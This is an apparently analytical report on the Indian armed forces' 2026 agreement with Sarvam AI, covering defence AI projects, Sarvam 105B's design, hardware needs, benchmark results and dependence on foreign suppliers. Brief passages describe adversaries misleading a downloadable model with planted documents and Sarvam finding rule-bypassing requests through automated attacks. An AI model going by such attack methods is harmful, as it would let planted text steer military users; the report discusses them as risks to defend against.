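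Neither account connects Sarvam with the operation. The Army was already planning a large language model for military use, which Sahni said would be fully working, after testing, within six months, or around April 2026. Sarvam's announcement came about six months after that date and doesn't explain how its models would fit with the Army's. The two may overlap if the Army's model works, but if it ran late or disappointed its users, that would help explain why the forces wanted a specialist company.

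### Other companies and universities

The count of more than 75 active projects comes from a March 2026 procurement analysis that NiftyTrader cites. It is a rough guide, because a small chatbot and a fleet-wide surveillance system would each count as one project.

The Navy has TRIDENT-SAMUDRA, a system built with the Indian company Blurgs Innovations and unveiled at the AI summit in February 2026. It uses data from satellites, underwater listening equipment and other sensors to identify and follow vessels across the Indian Ocean. That February, the Army and CoRover opened a laboratory built around CoRover's BharatGPT platform, which is separate from the government-backed BharatGen. The Army had also reached an agreement with the Indian Institute of Science in January, so the Army alone had at least two outside sources of AI expertise by the spring.

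The forces could also turn to other companies that build foundation models. The IndiaAI Mission received 506 proposals for such models, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a parliamentary report. The Mission selected 12 organisations, including Soket AI, which plans a model with 120 billion parameters, slightly larger than Sarvam's, and lists "defense readiness" among its design aims. However, a selected proposal is a long way from a model that soldiers can use. The government is separately developing a cluster of 3,000 advanced AI chips under its own control, mainly for sovereign and strategic needs.

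### Two reported plans involving Sarvam

In April 2026, it seemed that Sarvam's defence work might begin at a new research centre. Telecom Live's *Art of AI war*, citing officials, reported that talks about the ₹300 crore centre were at an advanced stage. According to Business Today, several units there would build systems for surveillance, reconnaissance and decision support, and train them on data about Indian terrain and climate.

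By early December, neither the ministry nor Sarvam appeared to have announced that the centre had gone ahead. The MoU covers some of the same work, so it could be a substitute for the centre or a first step towards it, or the talks could be continuing separately. The centre would have involved several companies and had a stated budget. If the MoU has replaced it, Sarvam has gained a more prominent position but lost the prospect of a known sum.

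The second plan concerns cyber defence. In July the government asked Sarvam and BharatGen to improve their existing models to match Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, according to Angel One's *Indian Government Working with Sarvam and BharatGen for Mythos-like AI Models* (2026), which credits The Economic Times. The aim was to protect critical infrastructure, which usually includes power grids and banks. As reported, this is a civilian project, and no announcement has linked it to HQ IDS.

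It could still matter to the forces, because a model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker as well as a defender. Priyadarshini reports that Indian officials now see AI as a possible offensive capability, including in cyber warfare. The request was also extremely ambitious, because the government was asking Sarvam's small model team to catch up with one of the best-funded AI companies in the world. No results had been reported by early December, and neither Indian developer is likely to have fully closed the gap by then.

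### Why the forces might want a general model

Operation Sindoor is a poor argument for hiring a language model company. By the Army's account, its officers and government partners built useful tools without one, and the most impressive of those tools worked on radar signals and weather. Business Today reported that the defence officials behind the proposed centre mainly needed to process huge amounts of data for command, communications, surveillance and faster targeting, which goes well beyond language models.

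Much of a headquarters' work, though, is still reading patrol reports, intercepted messages, equipment manuals and supply requests, and writing summaries and orders. A general model can help with all of this in several languages, and could also make the specialised tools easier to use. For example, an officer might ask in Hindi which Pakistani radars had moved overnight. An AI agent would query the electronic intelligence software, compare the answer with the previous day's and write a short summary. The electronic intelligence software would still do the difficult analysis, and the officer would need a way to see its original output in case the summary was wrong.

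Building such a model inside the forces would be expensive. According to NiftyTrader, Sarvam received ₹246.72 crore in money and computing from the IndiaAI Mission, almost two and a half times the Defence AI Project Agency's original annual budget. Gnani.ai, another selected company, put the cost of a much smaller voice model at ₹180 crore. The forces would also have to recruit engineers whom private companies want, and keep them as models improved. It makes sense to adapt a model that another part of government has already helped pay for.

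The forces could buy a stronger model from an American company, but they would then depend on that company and on the US government. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Anthropic's models drew attention to this risk in early 2026. An unnamed Indian official told Priyadarshini that a foundation model of India's own was becoming "a strategic imperative, even if we are still behind the curve".

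That is a reasonable trade for some jobs and a bad one for others. A slightly weaker model may be good enough to find a page in a truck manual. In cyber defence, a weaker model could miss a flaw that an attacker's better model finds. With an Indian supplier, the forces would still depend on a private company. Sarvam could raise its prices, refuse a particular use or lose its best engineers, although the Indian government would have far more influence over it than over a company in San Francisco.

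### Should all three services share one supplier?

The strongest argument for sharing is how the forces have developed AI so far. In Operation Sindoor, the Army had to combine about 23 applications to get a full picture of the battlefield. Any two programs that format maps, times or unit names differently need a translation between them, and each translation can fail. If new applications used the same formats and tools from the start, officers would have less to connect during a war.

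A common base might also keep the services from paying for the same thing more than once. The government laboratory's signals project and the Army's ECAS both analyse electronic intelligence. An outsider can't tell whether they do different jobs or whether one contributed to the other. Without a shared catalogue, neither could a naval officer looking for something to reuse. HQ IDS is well placed to keep one. A team that wanted to read old handwritten logbooks could then find out whether another service already had a program for it.

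These benefits come from common standards and shared code, which the forces could also get with several suppliers. The 2019 order gave the job of setting standards to a government agency, which has no reason to favour one company's product. Starting with a single supplier is quicker, because one company can make its own tools work together without negotiating with rivals. But if Sarvam's formats became the forces' standard by default, competitors would have to design their products to fit them, and the forces would find it harder to switch suppliers later.

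Sarvam has published the weights of its two main models under a licence that lets others use and modify them, so another company could take over the basic models if Sarvam failed. The armed forces would find it harder to replace the versions adapted to military data, the agent software and the engineers who know how a particular headquarters works. The ownership terms in the Navy's AI competition are one way to deal with this.

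A shared model could also give officers in all three services the same wrong answer, for example by misreading an abbreviation, and they could take their agreement as confirmation. An enemy who discovered how to mislead the model with a planted document could try the same trick on an Army headquarters and an airbase. Using a second model from another developer for important questions would help, though less if both developers had trained on similar text.

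The services also need different things. A ship's crew may care most about sonar. An air defence controller may have only seconds to react, so a slow model won't do, even if its answers are good. Army units need tools that work on portable equipment in the mountains. The Air Force has its own software unit and has openly doubted joint structures, so it may see little reason to replace a planning program its officers designed with a shared product.

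The forces could get most of the savings by sharing only the parts that don't vary by service, such as translation, document search, access controls and the software that runs the models. Each service would still choose its own sensor and weapons software, and Sarvam would compete for that work against experienced companies such as Blurgs. Nothing published about the MoU rules out this arrangement. Sarvam would have a smaller role than in the "AI fabric" it has described, but the services would be more likely to cooperate because they would give up less.

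## What can Sarvam's models do?

Sarvam's models are strongest at text and speech in Indian languages. Sarvam 105B, the only model the company named in its defence announcement, takes in and produces only text. In April 2026, independent testers ranked it below other open models of similar size. Sarvam released an update in November that did much better on the company's own tests. There is very little public evidence that Sarvam can do the satellite, sensor and targeting work in the announcement.

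### How Sarvam 105B works

Sarvam published the model's weights in early March 2026, a few weeks after unveiling it. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its weights for each piece of text. According to the model card, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, it uses 10.3 billion of its about 106 billion weights at a time.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Sarvam 105B, a component called a router sends each token to 8 of 128 "experts", which are blocks of parameters, and one further expert processes every token. The routing is repeated in layer after layer, and the next token may go to different experts. The division of labour among the experts develops during training, so the model probably has no expert for Hindi or for artillery, as the name might suggest.

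The model can take in about 128,000 tokens at once, or roughly 95,000 English words, which is enough for a long equipment manual. Sarvam ran its published tests with a limit of about half that, so the scores don't show how well the model handles its longest inputs.

Sarvam trained the model in India, on processors provided through the IndiaAI Mission. The company's technical report, *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*, describes three stages of training. The model first learned to predict text, using 12 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, mathematics and specialised material, a large share of them in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. It then learned from examples of good answers, including records of agents using tools. Finally, it attempted problems in mathematics, coding and web search, and training rewarded answers that passed automatic checks or met written criteria.

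Sarvam 105B covers all 22 languages listed in India's constitution. They include Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi and Kashmiri, which people also speak in Pakistan, so the model could help with intelligence work as well as Indian soldiers' paperwork. The list doesn't include Chinese, Tibetan or Pashto, and neither does Sarvam's published language test. Even Punjabi could be a problem, because Pakistanis and Indians write it in different scripts.

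The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the model, including for military purposes. The armed forces, or anyone else, could therefore inspect it and run it without asking Sarvam. An opponent could test documents on a downloaded copy until they found one that reliably misled it, and the same trick might work on a version that Sarvam had adapted for the Army.

Sarvam wrote its own safety rules for the model, drawing on the "constitutions" published by leading AI companies. It used automated attacks to find requests that got round the rules, and trained the model on safe answers to them. Some of the training examples covered risks specific to India. However, the tests in its technical report measure knowledge, reasoning and tool use, but not safety. Sarvam designed this safety training for public products. A military version would need different rules, since a model that refuses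 to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team. Whoever rewrote the rules would have to check that the model still refused what it should.

### How much memory it needs

The forces want to run AI on their own machines, which need enough memory to hold the model. Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model takes up 105 gigabytes (GB) at one byte per parameter, or 210 GB at two bytes, which is more precise. Many data-centre AI processors have 80 GB of memory, so the one-byte version needs at least two of them and the two-byte version at least three. Sarvam offers the one-byte version as a separate download, *sarvam-105b-fp8*.

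These are minimums for the weights alone. The processors also have to store working data for every token in each user's conversation. An online hardware calculator, ApX's *Sarvam-105B*, puts this at 36 kilobytes per token. One user who filled the 128,000-token limit would need about 4.6 GB, and 20 such users would need 92 GB, more than another processor can hold. Software also tends to split a model evenly across two, four or eight processors, and the sample code in Sarvam's model card uses four or eight.

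Using only 10.3 billion parameters per token cuts the processors' work to roughly a tenth of what it would be if the model used all its parameters, so answers come faster and use less electricity. It doesn't reduce the memory needed. The router picks experts afresh for each token, so all 128 have to be in memory for every layer that uses them. The computer could keep unused experts on a disk, but it would then have to fetch new ones constantly. At two bytes each, 10.3 billion parameters are about 21 GB. A fast disk that reads 7 GB a second would need up to three seconds to load them for a single token, so a short paragraph could take several minutes.

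Compression reduces the memory a model needs. Sarvam's November update, Sarvam-105B-1711, comes in a version that stores most parameters in four bits. At half a byte each, 105 billion parameters would take up 52.5 GB, but the file is 65 GB, probably because some parts stay at higher precision and the format needs extra numbers for scaling. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that this version fits on one 96 GB graphics card. A brigade headquarters could then run it on a single workstation instead of a server. Compression can also make a model less accurate, so the forces should test the compressed version if they plan to use it.

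Sarvam's next model could need far more hardware. In July 2026 the company announced plans for one with more than a trillion parameters (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). At one byte per parameter, the weights would need at least thirteen 80 GB processors, which is manageable in a data centre but would be difficult to accommodate on a frigate.

### Sarvam's other models

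Sarvam released a smaller model, Sarvam 30B, alongside the 105B. It uses 2.4 billion parameters per token and can take in about 65,000 tokens. Sarvam has adapted it to run on laptops, and at four bits per parameter its weights would take up about 16 GB. It also powers Samvaad, the company's voice service. It may be the more practical model for a military post with poor communications and one computer.

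Both models are a step up from Sarvam-M, which the company released in May 2025. Sarvam made that model by further training Mistral Small 3.1, an open model from the French company Mistral, according to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m*. Sarvam trained the 30B and 105B from scratch, which is much harder than adapting an existing model.

Sarvam's Saaras model turns speech into text, and Bulbul reads text aloud. Sarvam Vision reads text from scans and photographs in several Indian languages. *India’s Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, an article from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), says these products beat Google's Gemini and ChatGPT on tests that matter in India. The article reads almost like advertising, but a small company could plausibly lead in a task as narrow as reading Indian scripts.

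Sarvam has released new products quickly since the summer. In July it announced a platform on which customers can adapt new models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, according to the news agency ANI's report *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026). In early November it launched Prism, a "decision-making model" for businesses that is built on Sarvam 105B and responds in 44 milliseconds, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*. Sarvam has not said that Prism is for military decision support. On 22 November, Sarvam promised more models for vision, speech and small devices within two weeks, according to Faisal's *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (2026).

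### Sarvam's own test results

At launch, Sarvam compared the 105B with three open models of similar size. It did well in mathematics and science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 78.7%, compared with 75.0% for GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 80.1% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. It scored highest of the four on Tau2, in which a model has to use software tools during a long conversation with a customer.

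It did worse on some tests closer to office work. This matters because staff officers need clear summaries in a fixed format far more often than they need competition mathematics. The model card shows it last of the four on Writing Bench, which tests writing quality, and third on IF Eval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit. It also came last at repairing faults in real software, with 45.0%.

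On the software test, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next scores 60.9% in the model card, well ahead of Sarvam, but 34.46% in the technical report, well behind it. Sarvam doesn't explain the difference. The report also gives two scores for Sarvam 30B on the same mathematics test, 80.0% in a table and 88.3% in the text, where someone seems to have copied the 105B's result. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but a careful buyer would want to rerun the tests.

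Sarvam built its own test for Indian languages. It translated 110 English prompts into the 22 languages, each in its usual script and in the Latin letters many Indians use for texting. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers. On average, Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons across all the qualities Gemini judged, such as fluency and usefulness. Including the Latin versions was a good idea, since soldiers text this way too. But prompts translated from English may miss how people really ask questions in Odia or Santali, and an AI judge's results need some checking by human speakers. The prompts covered general chat, science, mathematics and coding, but not military material such as patrol reports or radio logs.

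### Independent tests and newer competitors

In *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (April 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave the 105B a score of 18 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. GLM-4.5-Air scored 23, Mistral Small 4 scored 27 and gpt-oss-120B scored 33. In Sarvam's model card, however, the 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of 15 tests.

The choice of tests probably explains much of this difference. Many of Sarvam's were mathematics and knowledge tests on which all four models did well. Artificial Analysis included harder practical tasks. On TerminalBench Hard, where an agent has to complete tasks on a computer by typing commands, Sarvam 105B succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. Sarvam 105B did better on a separate index of other agent tasks, scoring 25 to GLM-4.5-Air's 21.

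The most worrying result for the armed forces is Sarvam 105B's score of −60 on a test of factual knowledge. The test adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and gives no penalty for declining to answer. A model that answered 100 questions and got 80 wrong would score −60. According to Artificial Analysis, Sarvam's models tried to answer far more questions than they should have. An officer can work with a model that declines to give a missile's range, but a confident wrong number could end up in a plan. Letting the model look up answers in the right reference document would help, but it could still make something up when the document didn't cover the question.

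Sarvam argued in its technical report that the fairest comparison is with models of similar size, because other companies build their newest models with much larger computer clusters and budgets. That is reasonable for judging Sarvam's engineers, but a military user cares more about what else is available, and better models were available even at launch. LLM Stats, a comparison site, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which came out a day before Sarvam published the 105B's weights, at 92.8% on GPQA. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% and Sarvam 105B scored 49.5%. GPT-5.4's weights are not public, but Sarvam 105B was also well behind an open model, Kimi K2.5, released in China in January 2026. LLM Stats' *Kimi K2.5 vs Sarvam-105B Comparison* lists Kimi K2.5 at 87.6% on GPQA and 74.9% on BrowseComp.

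Competing models then improved quickly. In August, the programmer Willison (2026) reported a score of 52 on the Intelligence Index for Qwen 3.8 27B, an open Chinese model with about a quarter as many parameters as Sarvam's. The much larger open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53. Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time and doesn't seem to have published a score for Sarvam 105B on the current version, so these figures may not be on the same scale as Sarvam's 18 from April. However, a revision is unlikely to explain the 34-point gap between Qwen and Sarvam, and size can't explain it because Qwen is the smaller model.

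Other companies are working on Indian languages. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's researchers tried different amounts of Indian-language text when training one of their open models. The average score on four tests rose from 63.1 to 65.6 when the share of that text increased from 10% to 30%. They plan to release the artificial training text and the tools that made it, which will help anyone who wants to compete with Sarvam in Indian languages, its strongest area.

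### The November update

Sarvam-105B-1711 is the same size as the original and is meant to be better at following instructions, using tools and handling Indian languages. It can take in 160,000 tokens. It averaged 73.9 across eight tests of conversational agents, up from 42.6 for the original, according to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. In a comparison that Kanchwala found in a user's post on X, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 66.3.

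If these results hold up outside Sarvam, the company has made a big improvement in nine months. However, Sarvam ran the tests itself, and it warns in its model card that nobody has checked the results in real workplaces such as banks or government offices. The tests cover the skills Sarvam set out to improve, and they don't show whether the new version still invents facts or fails at command-line work.

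The Indian-language results depend heavily on the test. The original model won 90% of its comparisons in March. On the measure Sarvam used in November, the same model scored 30.1 and the update 79.1. Both results can be correct, because a model can beat other poor models and still fall well short of a fixed standard. A reader who saw only the March figure would have missed how much the model could still improve.

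Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar called the update "one of the best Flash-Lite class models, open or closed". Flash-Lite is Google's range of small, cheap models, which are much less capable than its best models. A model of that class may be all the Army needs to translate a supply request, but it would be a poor choice for finding weaknesses in an enemy's software.

Sarvam runs a service called Token Factory, through which customers can use open models from other developers, including foreign ones. Some critics argued that this strays from Sarvam's purpose of building Indian models. Kumar replied that the service uses processors Sarvam obtained privately, and that many Indian companies need fast answers and want their data to stay in the country. He also said that it doesn't conflict with training new models. The service could help the armed forces, since Sarvam could offer them a stronger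 model from another developer where its own is too weak. The forces would need to know which model each application used, because Sarvam has promised them AI built in India.

### What Chanakya offers

When Sarvam launched Chanakya, its defence division, in March, it promised a system that would run on the customer's premises without outside connections, accept several types of data, and provide agents "for institutions where failure isn't an option", according to Firstpost (2026). Business Today (2026) reported that the data would include text and images, and that Sarvam describes the system as "dual use", for both businesses and defence.

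The offline installation is the easiest of these promises to believe, because anyone can download Sarvam's main models and run them without an internet connection. Keeping such a system up to date and secure for years is harder. Sarvam's on-premises project for the Aadhaar agency, planned for 10 languages according to PIB, is useful practice, but engineers and spare parts can reach a secure government office more easily than a base in Ladakh.

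Sarvam 105B can't accept images, so Chanakya must use at least one other model for them. Sarvam Vision could handle scanned documents. To answer general questions about photographs, such as what a vehicle is carrying, Sarvam would need a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. An undated NVIDIA customer story lists such models among the things Sarvam still planned to build.

The company also sells agent software to businesses. According to Sarvam, the software records every action an agent takes, lets administrators limit what each user can do, and can run without a connection to outside networks. Customers can also use another developer's model in it, which would be valuable to the forces because they could replace a weak model without rebuilding the rest of the system. The security certificates Sarvam advertises are ordinary commercial ones, and military systems normally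 need a separate approval.

The promise about failure is marketing, since agents from every developer fail sometimes. The original Sarvam 105B failed nearly all the command-line tasks that Artificial Analysis gave it. Web search is one of its better skills, and at launch it beat two similar-sized models on BrowseComp, but it couldn't search the web on an air-gapped network, which has no internet connection. It would have to search the forces' own databases, which have their own formats and abbreviations, and it's hard to tell from the public results how well it would do.

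### Which of the planned work can Sarvam do?

The evidence is strongest for knowledge management. Sarvam's models can read scanned pages, handle 22 Indian languages and summarise long documents. If the Army had 40,000 old maintenance reports, some in handwritten Hindi, Sarvam Vision could turn them into text and the 105B model could help a mechanic search them. The main danger is an invented answer, which the software could make less likely to mislead by always showing the original page. The forces could test this within a few weeks on unclassified reports.

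Training is promising too, at least for lessons and practice questions. Sarvam's models could explain a radio manual to a recruit in Tamil, and Bulbul could read it aloud. The company demonstrated tutoring in its technical report. Simulators and war games are different because they have to model how ships move or how far a radar can detect a target. A language model could play an opposing commander or write the scenario, but other software would have to do those calculations.

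Hindustan Times lists research as one of the areas but doesn't explain what that covers. If it means developing new military models together, Sarvam has already shown that it can train a large model from scratch, which few companies in India have done. If the forces want an assistant for scientists, open models stronger than Sarvam's are available.

Decision support could range from a daily summary to a recommended plan of attack. Summaries are close to what Sarvam already does for businesses, but the models' weak writing scores are a reason to check the quality. Neither the model card nor the technical report includes a test of recommending military actions, and good results in mathematics don't show how well the models would do this.

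Operational work might include translating intercepted radio messages, to which Sarvam's speech products are relevant. Those products have mostly handled people who want to be understood, such as customers calling an insurer. A Pakistani radio operator may use slang and code words over a bad signal, possibly in a language that Sarvam doesn't cover. The company would need recordings from the forces to find out how much worse its software does on such messages, and probably to improve it.

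The case is much weaker for the geospatial and perception systems. Business Standard names them among the tools that all three services would share, but gives no product name, specification or test result. Reading a satellite image is a very different problem from reading a page, because letters are designed to be easy to tell apart, while a truck seen from orbit may be a few blurred dots under a camouflage net. Geospatial software also has to give the truck's coordinates, which even a correct description of the truck doesn't provide.

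Target acquisition and data fusion have the same problem. To combine a radar track with a drone's video, software has to compare times, positions and speeds, allow for each sensor's errors and work out whether both sensors have detected the same object. Engineers do this with specialised mathematical methods that have little to do with language models. Sarvam could hire people who know these methods, work with a company that already sells such a system or adapt open models for images. It may also have products it can't show in public. The forces could test the software by hiding 50 vehicles on a training range and measuring how many it finds, how many false alarms it raises and how far off its positions are.

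The "AI fabric" would depend on Sarvam's skill at connecting other people's systems. The company has some experience of this, because an agent that answers a bank's customers has to work with the bank's databases. But those databases usually have documented interfaces, and they rarely have to work while someone is jamming the network. A small test connecting one Army system and one Navy system would show more about Sarvam's chances than any of its scores on language tests.

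## How independent of foreign suppliers would the system be?

Once Sarvam's models were running on the forces' own computers, no foreign company could easily switch them off, but the forces would still need foreign processors to repair or expand those computers or to train much better models. In Prokerala's version of the announcement, Sarvam promised an AI layer "built in India and deployed on sovereign infrastructure". The claim that it is built in India is largely justified. Whether the infrastructure is sovereign depends on what the word means, because the Indian machines Sarvam has used, and the Indian-designed ones it plans to use, contain American processors.

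With the forces' own computers still undisclosed, this table goes by the suppliers Sarvam already has or has announced.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Indian? | If foreign supply stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Nvidia, Intel | No | Installed ones keep working, but spares run out |
| Servers | C-DAC, a government computing centre | Indian design and assembly, foreign chips | Factories can't build more without chips |
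| Data centres | Yotta; planned sites in Odisha and Tamil Nadu | Yes | Sites stay open but can't add computing power |
| Training software | Nvidia | No, but much of it is open source | Existing copies work, without Nvidia's help or fixes |
| Model weights | Sarvam | Yes | No effect |
| Training data | Web pages, Indian-language text, some Nvidia data | Mixed | Downloaded copies remain |
| Applications | Sarvam | Yes | They keep working unless they call a foreign online service |
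| Staff | Sarvam and partner firms | Mainly based in India | Little direct effect |
| Ownership | Founders, HCLTech, American funds, Nvidia | Mixed | Sarvam has fewer places to raise money |

### The processors and the subsidy

Sarvam trained its models on H100 processors, which Nvidia designs in California and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. The IndiaAI Mission gave Sarvam the use of 4,096 of them for six months, according to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam's Open Source Leap in AI*. Yotta, an Indian data-centre company, housed them in India. Nvidia also made the network that connected them, according to NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*. Processors training one model have to exchange results constantly, so a slow network would leave many of them idle.

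The government subsidy for the project bought time on American processors. The project cost ₹246.71 crore (about 2.5 billion rupees), and the subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, or 40%, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. If Sarvam used every processor around the clock, the full cost comes to about ₹138 per processor per hour. The Press Information Bureau later put the IndiaAI Mission's support at ₹246.72 crore, almost exactly the whole cost, probably because the government had raised the subsidy for foundation models to 100%, as reported in Outlook Business' headline. However, Free Press Journal still gave the limit as 40% in June 2026, so it isn't certain how much Sarvam itself paid.

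The wider IndiaAI Mission also relies on foreign processors. It has a budget of ₹10,372 crore and has brought more than 38,000 processors into a shared pool, according to Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) calls computing power India's main bottleneck in AI and writes that it comes from Nvidia's and Google's processors.

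### Servers and data centres

Sarvam has signed a separate memorandum of understanding with the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which builds India's PARAM supercomputers. Sarvam's models and applications are to run on C-DAC's Rudra servers, starting with customers who care as much about the hardware as the model. Sarvam quoted its co-founder Vivek Raghavan as saying that "Sovereign AI is only as sovereign as the hardware it runs on" and that C-DAC's machines would close the last gap and make the system Indian "from silicon to application".

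Rudra doesn't meet that standard. C-DAC designs the servers and two Indian companies, VVDN and Kaynes, manufacture them, but the processors come from suppliers such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, the Ministry of Science and Technology told Parliament in *Indigenous Initiatives for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Specific Supercomputers* (2025). At the time, C-DAC's supercomputers contained 6,000 of the servers, and the manufacturers were building 1,500 more. The government was still only considering an Indian processor.

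The server depends on foreign suppliers for more than its main chip. Its second generation has an Intel processor, an Intel chipset and management firmware derived from Intel's, according to the National Supercomputing Mission's *Rudra-SPX*. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a machine. The Machine Maker's *AMI and C-DAC Collaborate to Develop Next-Gen Intel Servers for Indian Market* reports that C-DAC chose the Indian arm of AMI, an American firmware company, to write the start-up code for its next Intel-based server.

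These servers could still be useful to the forces. The first generation has room for two accelerator cards, according to the National Supercomputing Mission's *Rudra-I*. With two 80 GB cards, it could hold the 105 GB version of Sarvam 105B and have 55 GB left for users' conversations. Training would be harder. The larger of C-DAC's two 2026 entries in the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers uses Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100s that Sarvam trained on. Owning the design also lets Indian engineers repair a circuit board, check it for parts that shouldn't be there and adapt it for a vehicle or a ship, even without an Indian processor.

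Sarvam also has an agreement with IBM, announced on 31 July, according to IANS's *IBM partners Sarvam to strengthen India's sovereign AI ecosystem* (2026). IBM provides its "sovereign core", the computing platform that Sarvam's models run on. IBM is American, so "sovereign" here means that customers control the machines and keep their data on them. Sarvam says the companies are targeting government departments and regulated businesses, for uses such as handling citizens' complaints by phone, and will demonstrate the system at an IBM centre in Lucknow. If supply were cut off, a military unit using this platform could lose IBM's security fixes, and the licence would determine whether it could legally keep running the software. C-DAC therefore looks like a better partner for secret work.

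The centres that Sarvam is planning with two states would be much larger. Odisha signed a memorandum of understanding on 6 February 2026 for 50 megawatts. Tamil Nadu's centre would have 20 megawatts and be in a research park that also involves IIT Madras. At very roughly 1.5 kilowatts per processor, including cooling, 50 megawatts could power more than 30,000 processors, not far short of the IndiaAI Mission's whole pool. Sarvam describes uses in mining, farming and public services, not defence. Someone would also have to buy the processors, most likely from Nvidia.

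Indian companies can supply more of a data centre's other parts. Bhandari notes that some are among the world's top ten suppliers of backup power equipment and switchgear. But he warns that Indian firms may prefer cheap Chinese hardware to Indian products. That would be worse for the armed forces than depending on the United States, because China is one of the countries they prepare to fight.

### Software, weights and data

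The weights, which Sarvam trained from scratch, are the most independent part of the system. A copy of them keeps working whatever happens to Sarvam or Nvidia.

Sarvam produced the weights mostly with Nvidia's tools. It used NeMo and Megatron-LM to divide the training among thousands of processors, and other NeMo tools to prepare the data and refine the finished models, according to Puri's *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*. Much of this software is open source, so Indian engineers could maintain their own copies. But the lower-level software that runs programs on Nvidia's processors is largely proprietary, and Nvidia has also helped speed up Sarvam's models on its hardware. Sarvam could move to another manufacturer's chips, but its engineers would have to redo some of that work, and the models might run more slowly at first.

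An air-gapped system would at least not depend on Nvidia's Cloud Functions, an online service that Sarvam uses to deploy models quickly. Sarvam would need another way to install and manage its models there.

Some of the training data came from Nvidia's Nemotron collections. Sarvam already has that data, so a later ban would affect only new releases. Sarvam used Google's Gemini 3 as the judge in its Indian-language test, but that model would be easy to replace.

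The Press Information Bureau says that Sarvam's platform is "developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India". That is close to accurate about where the work happens, but it leaves out where the tools come from.

### Owners and staff

Sarvam's legal name, the one to look for in contracts, is Axonwise Private Limited, according to Bar & Bench's *Trilegal, TT&A, Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas act on Sarvam AI*. Its biggest fundraising came in two parts in 2026. In June, Sarvam raised $234 million, including $150 million from the Indian company HCLTech, according to Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (2026). The American firm Bessemer also invested, as did two existing shareholders, America's Khosla Ventures and Peak XV, formerly the Indian arm of the American firm Sequoia. In August, Nvidia, Glade Brook, Gaja and Activate invested another $74 million, according to Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads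 USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026).

The founders kept 38.44% and Nvidia got 1.66%, according to Venture Intelligence's *Sarvam AI raises $74-M in Series B extension led by NVIDIA*. At the round's valuation, Nvidia's share was worth about $25 million. If HCLTech still has its 10.5%, it and the founders together own about 49%. The Indian government may also own a small stake. In return for the computing support, it received debentures, a kind of loan that must later convert into shares, and Free Press Journal reported in June that they were likely to become a stake of 1% to 2%. No one seems to have publicly confirmed the conversion.

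Foreign shareholders with small stakes couldn't order Sarvam to turn off an Army system. Some investors negotiate a veto over a sale or a major change of business, but Sarvam hasn't publicly said what rights its shareholders have. Nvidia's stake gives it a reason to want Sarvam to succeed, but Nvidia would still have to obey an American export ban.

Funding is a more realistic worry. Venture Intelligence reports that Sarvam had operating income of about ₹2 crore and a net loss of about ₹102 crore in the 2025 financial year. Its income has probably grown a lot since then, but a company with losses this large depends on investors. If American funds had to stop investing, Sarvam would need more money from HCLTech, other Indian companies or the government.

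Sarvam's staff are mainly based in India, so they would be the hardest input for a foreign government to cut off. A bigger risk is that a foreign rival could hire them. The model team is so small that Sarvam could lose important knowledge if five members left.

### How likely is a cut-off?

American policy towards India has changed quickly. In January 2025, the US government announced a rule that would let India get advanced chips only under licence, but it withdrew the rule that May. In February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains meant to give trusted partners access to American technology. Raja Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, says this helped renew the two countries' technology relationship after a turbulent 2025. Bhandari adds that the United States should assure partners that it won't withdraw the technology arbitrarily, which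 suggests that India can't yet count on keeping its access.

In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026). India wasn't on the list. The aim was to stop China from using Nvidia's chips through data centres abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration tightens AI chip export rules* (2026).

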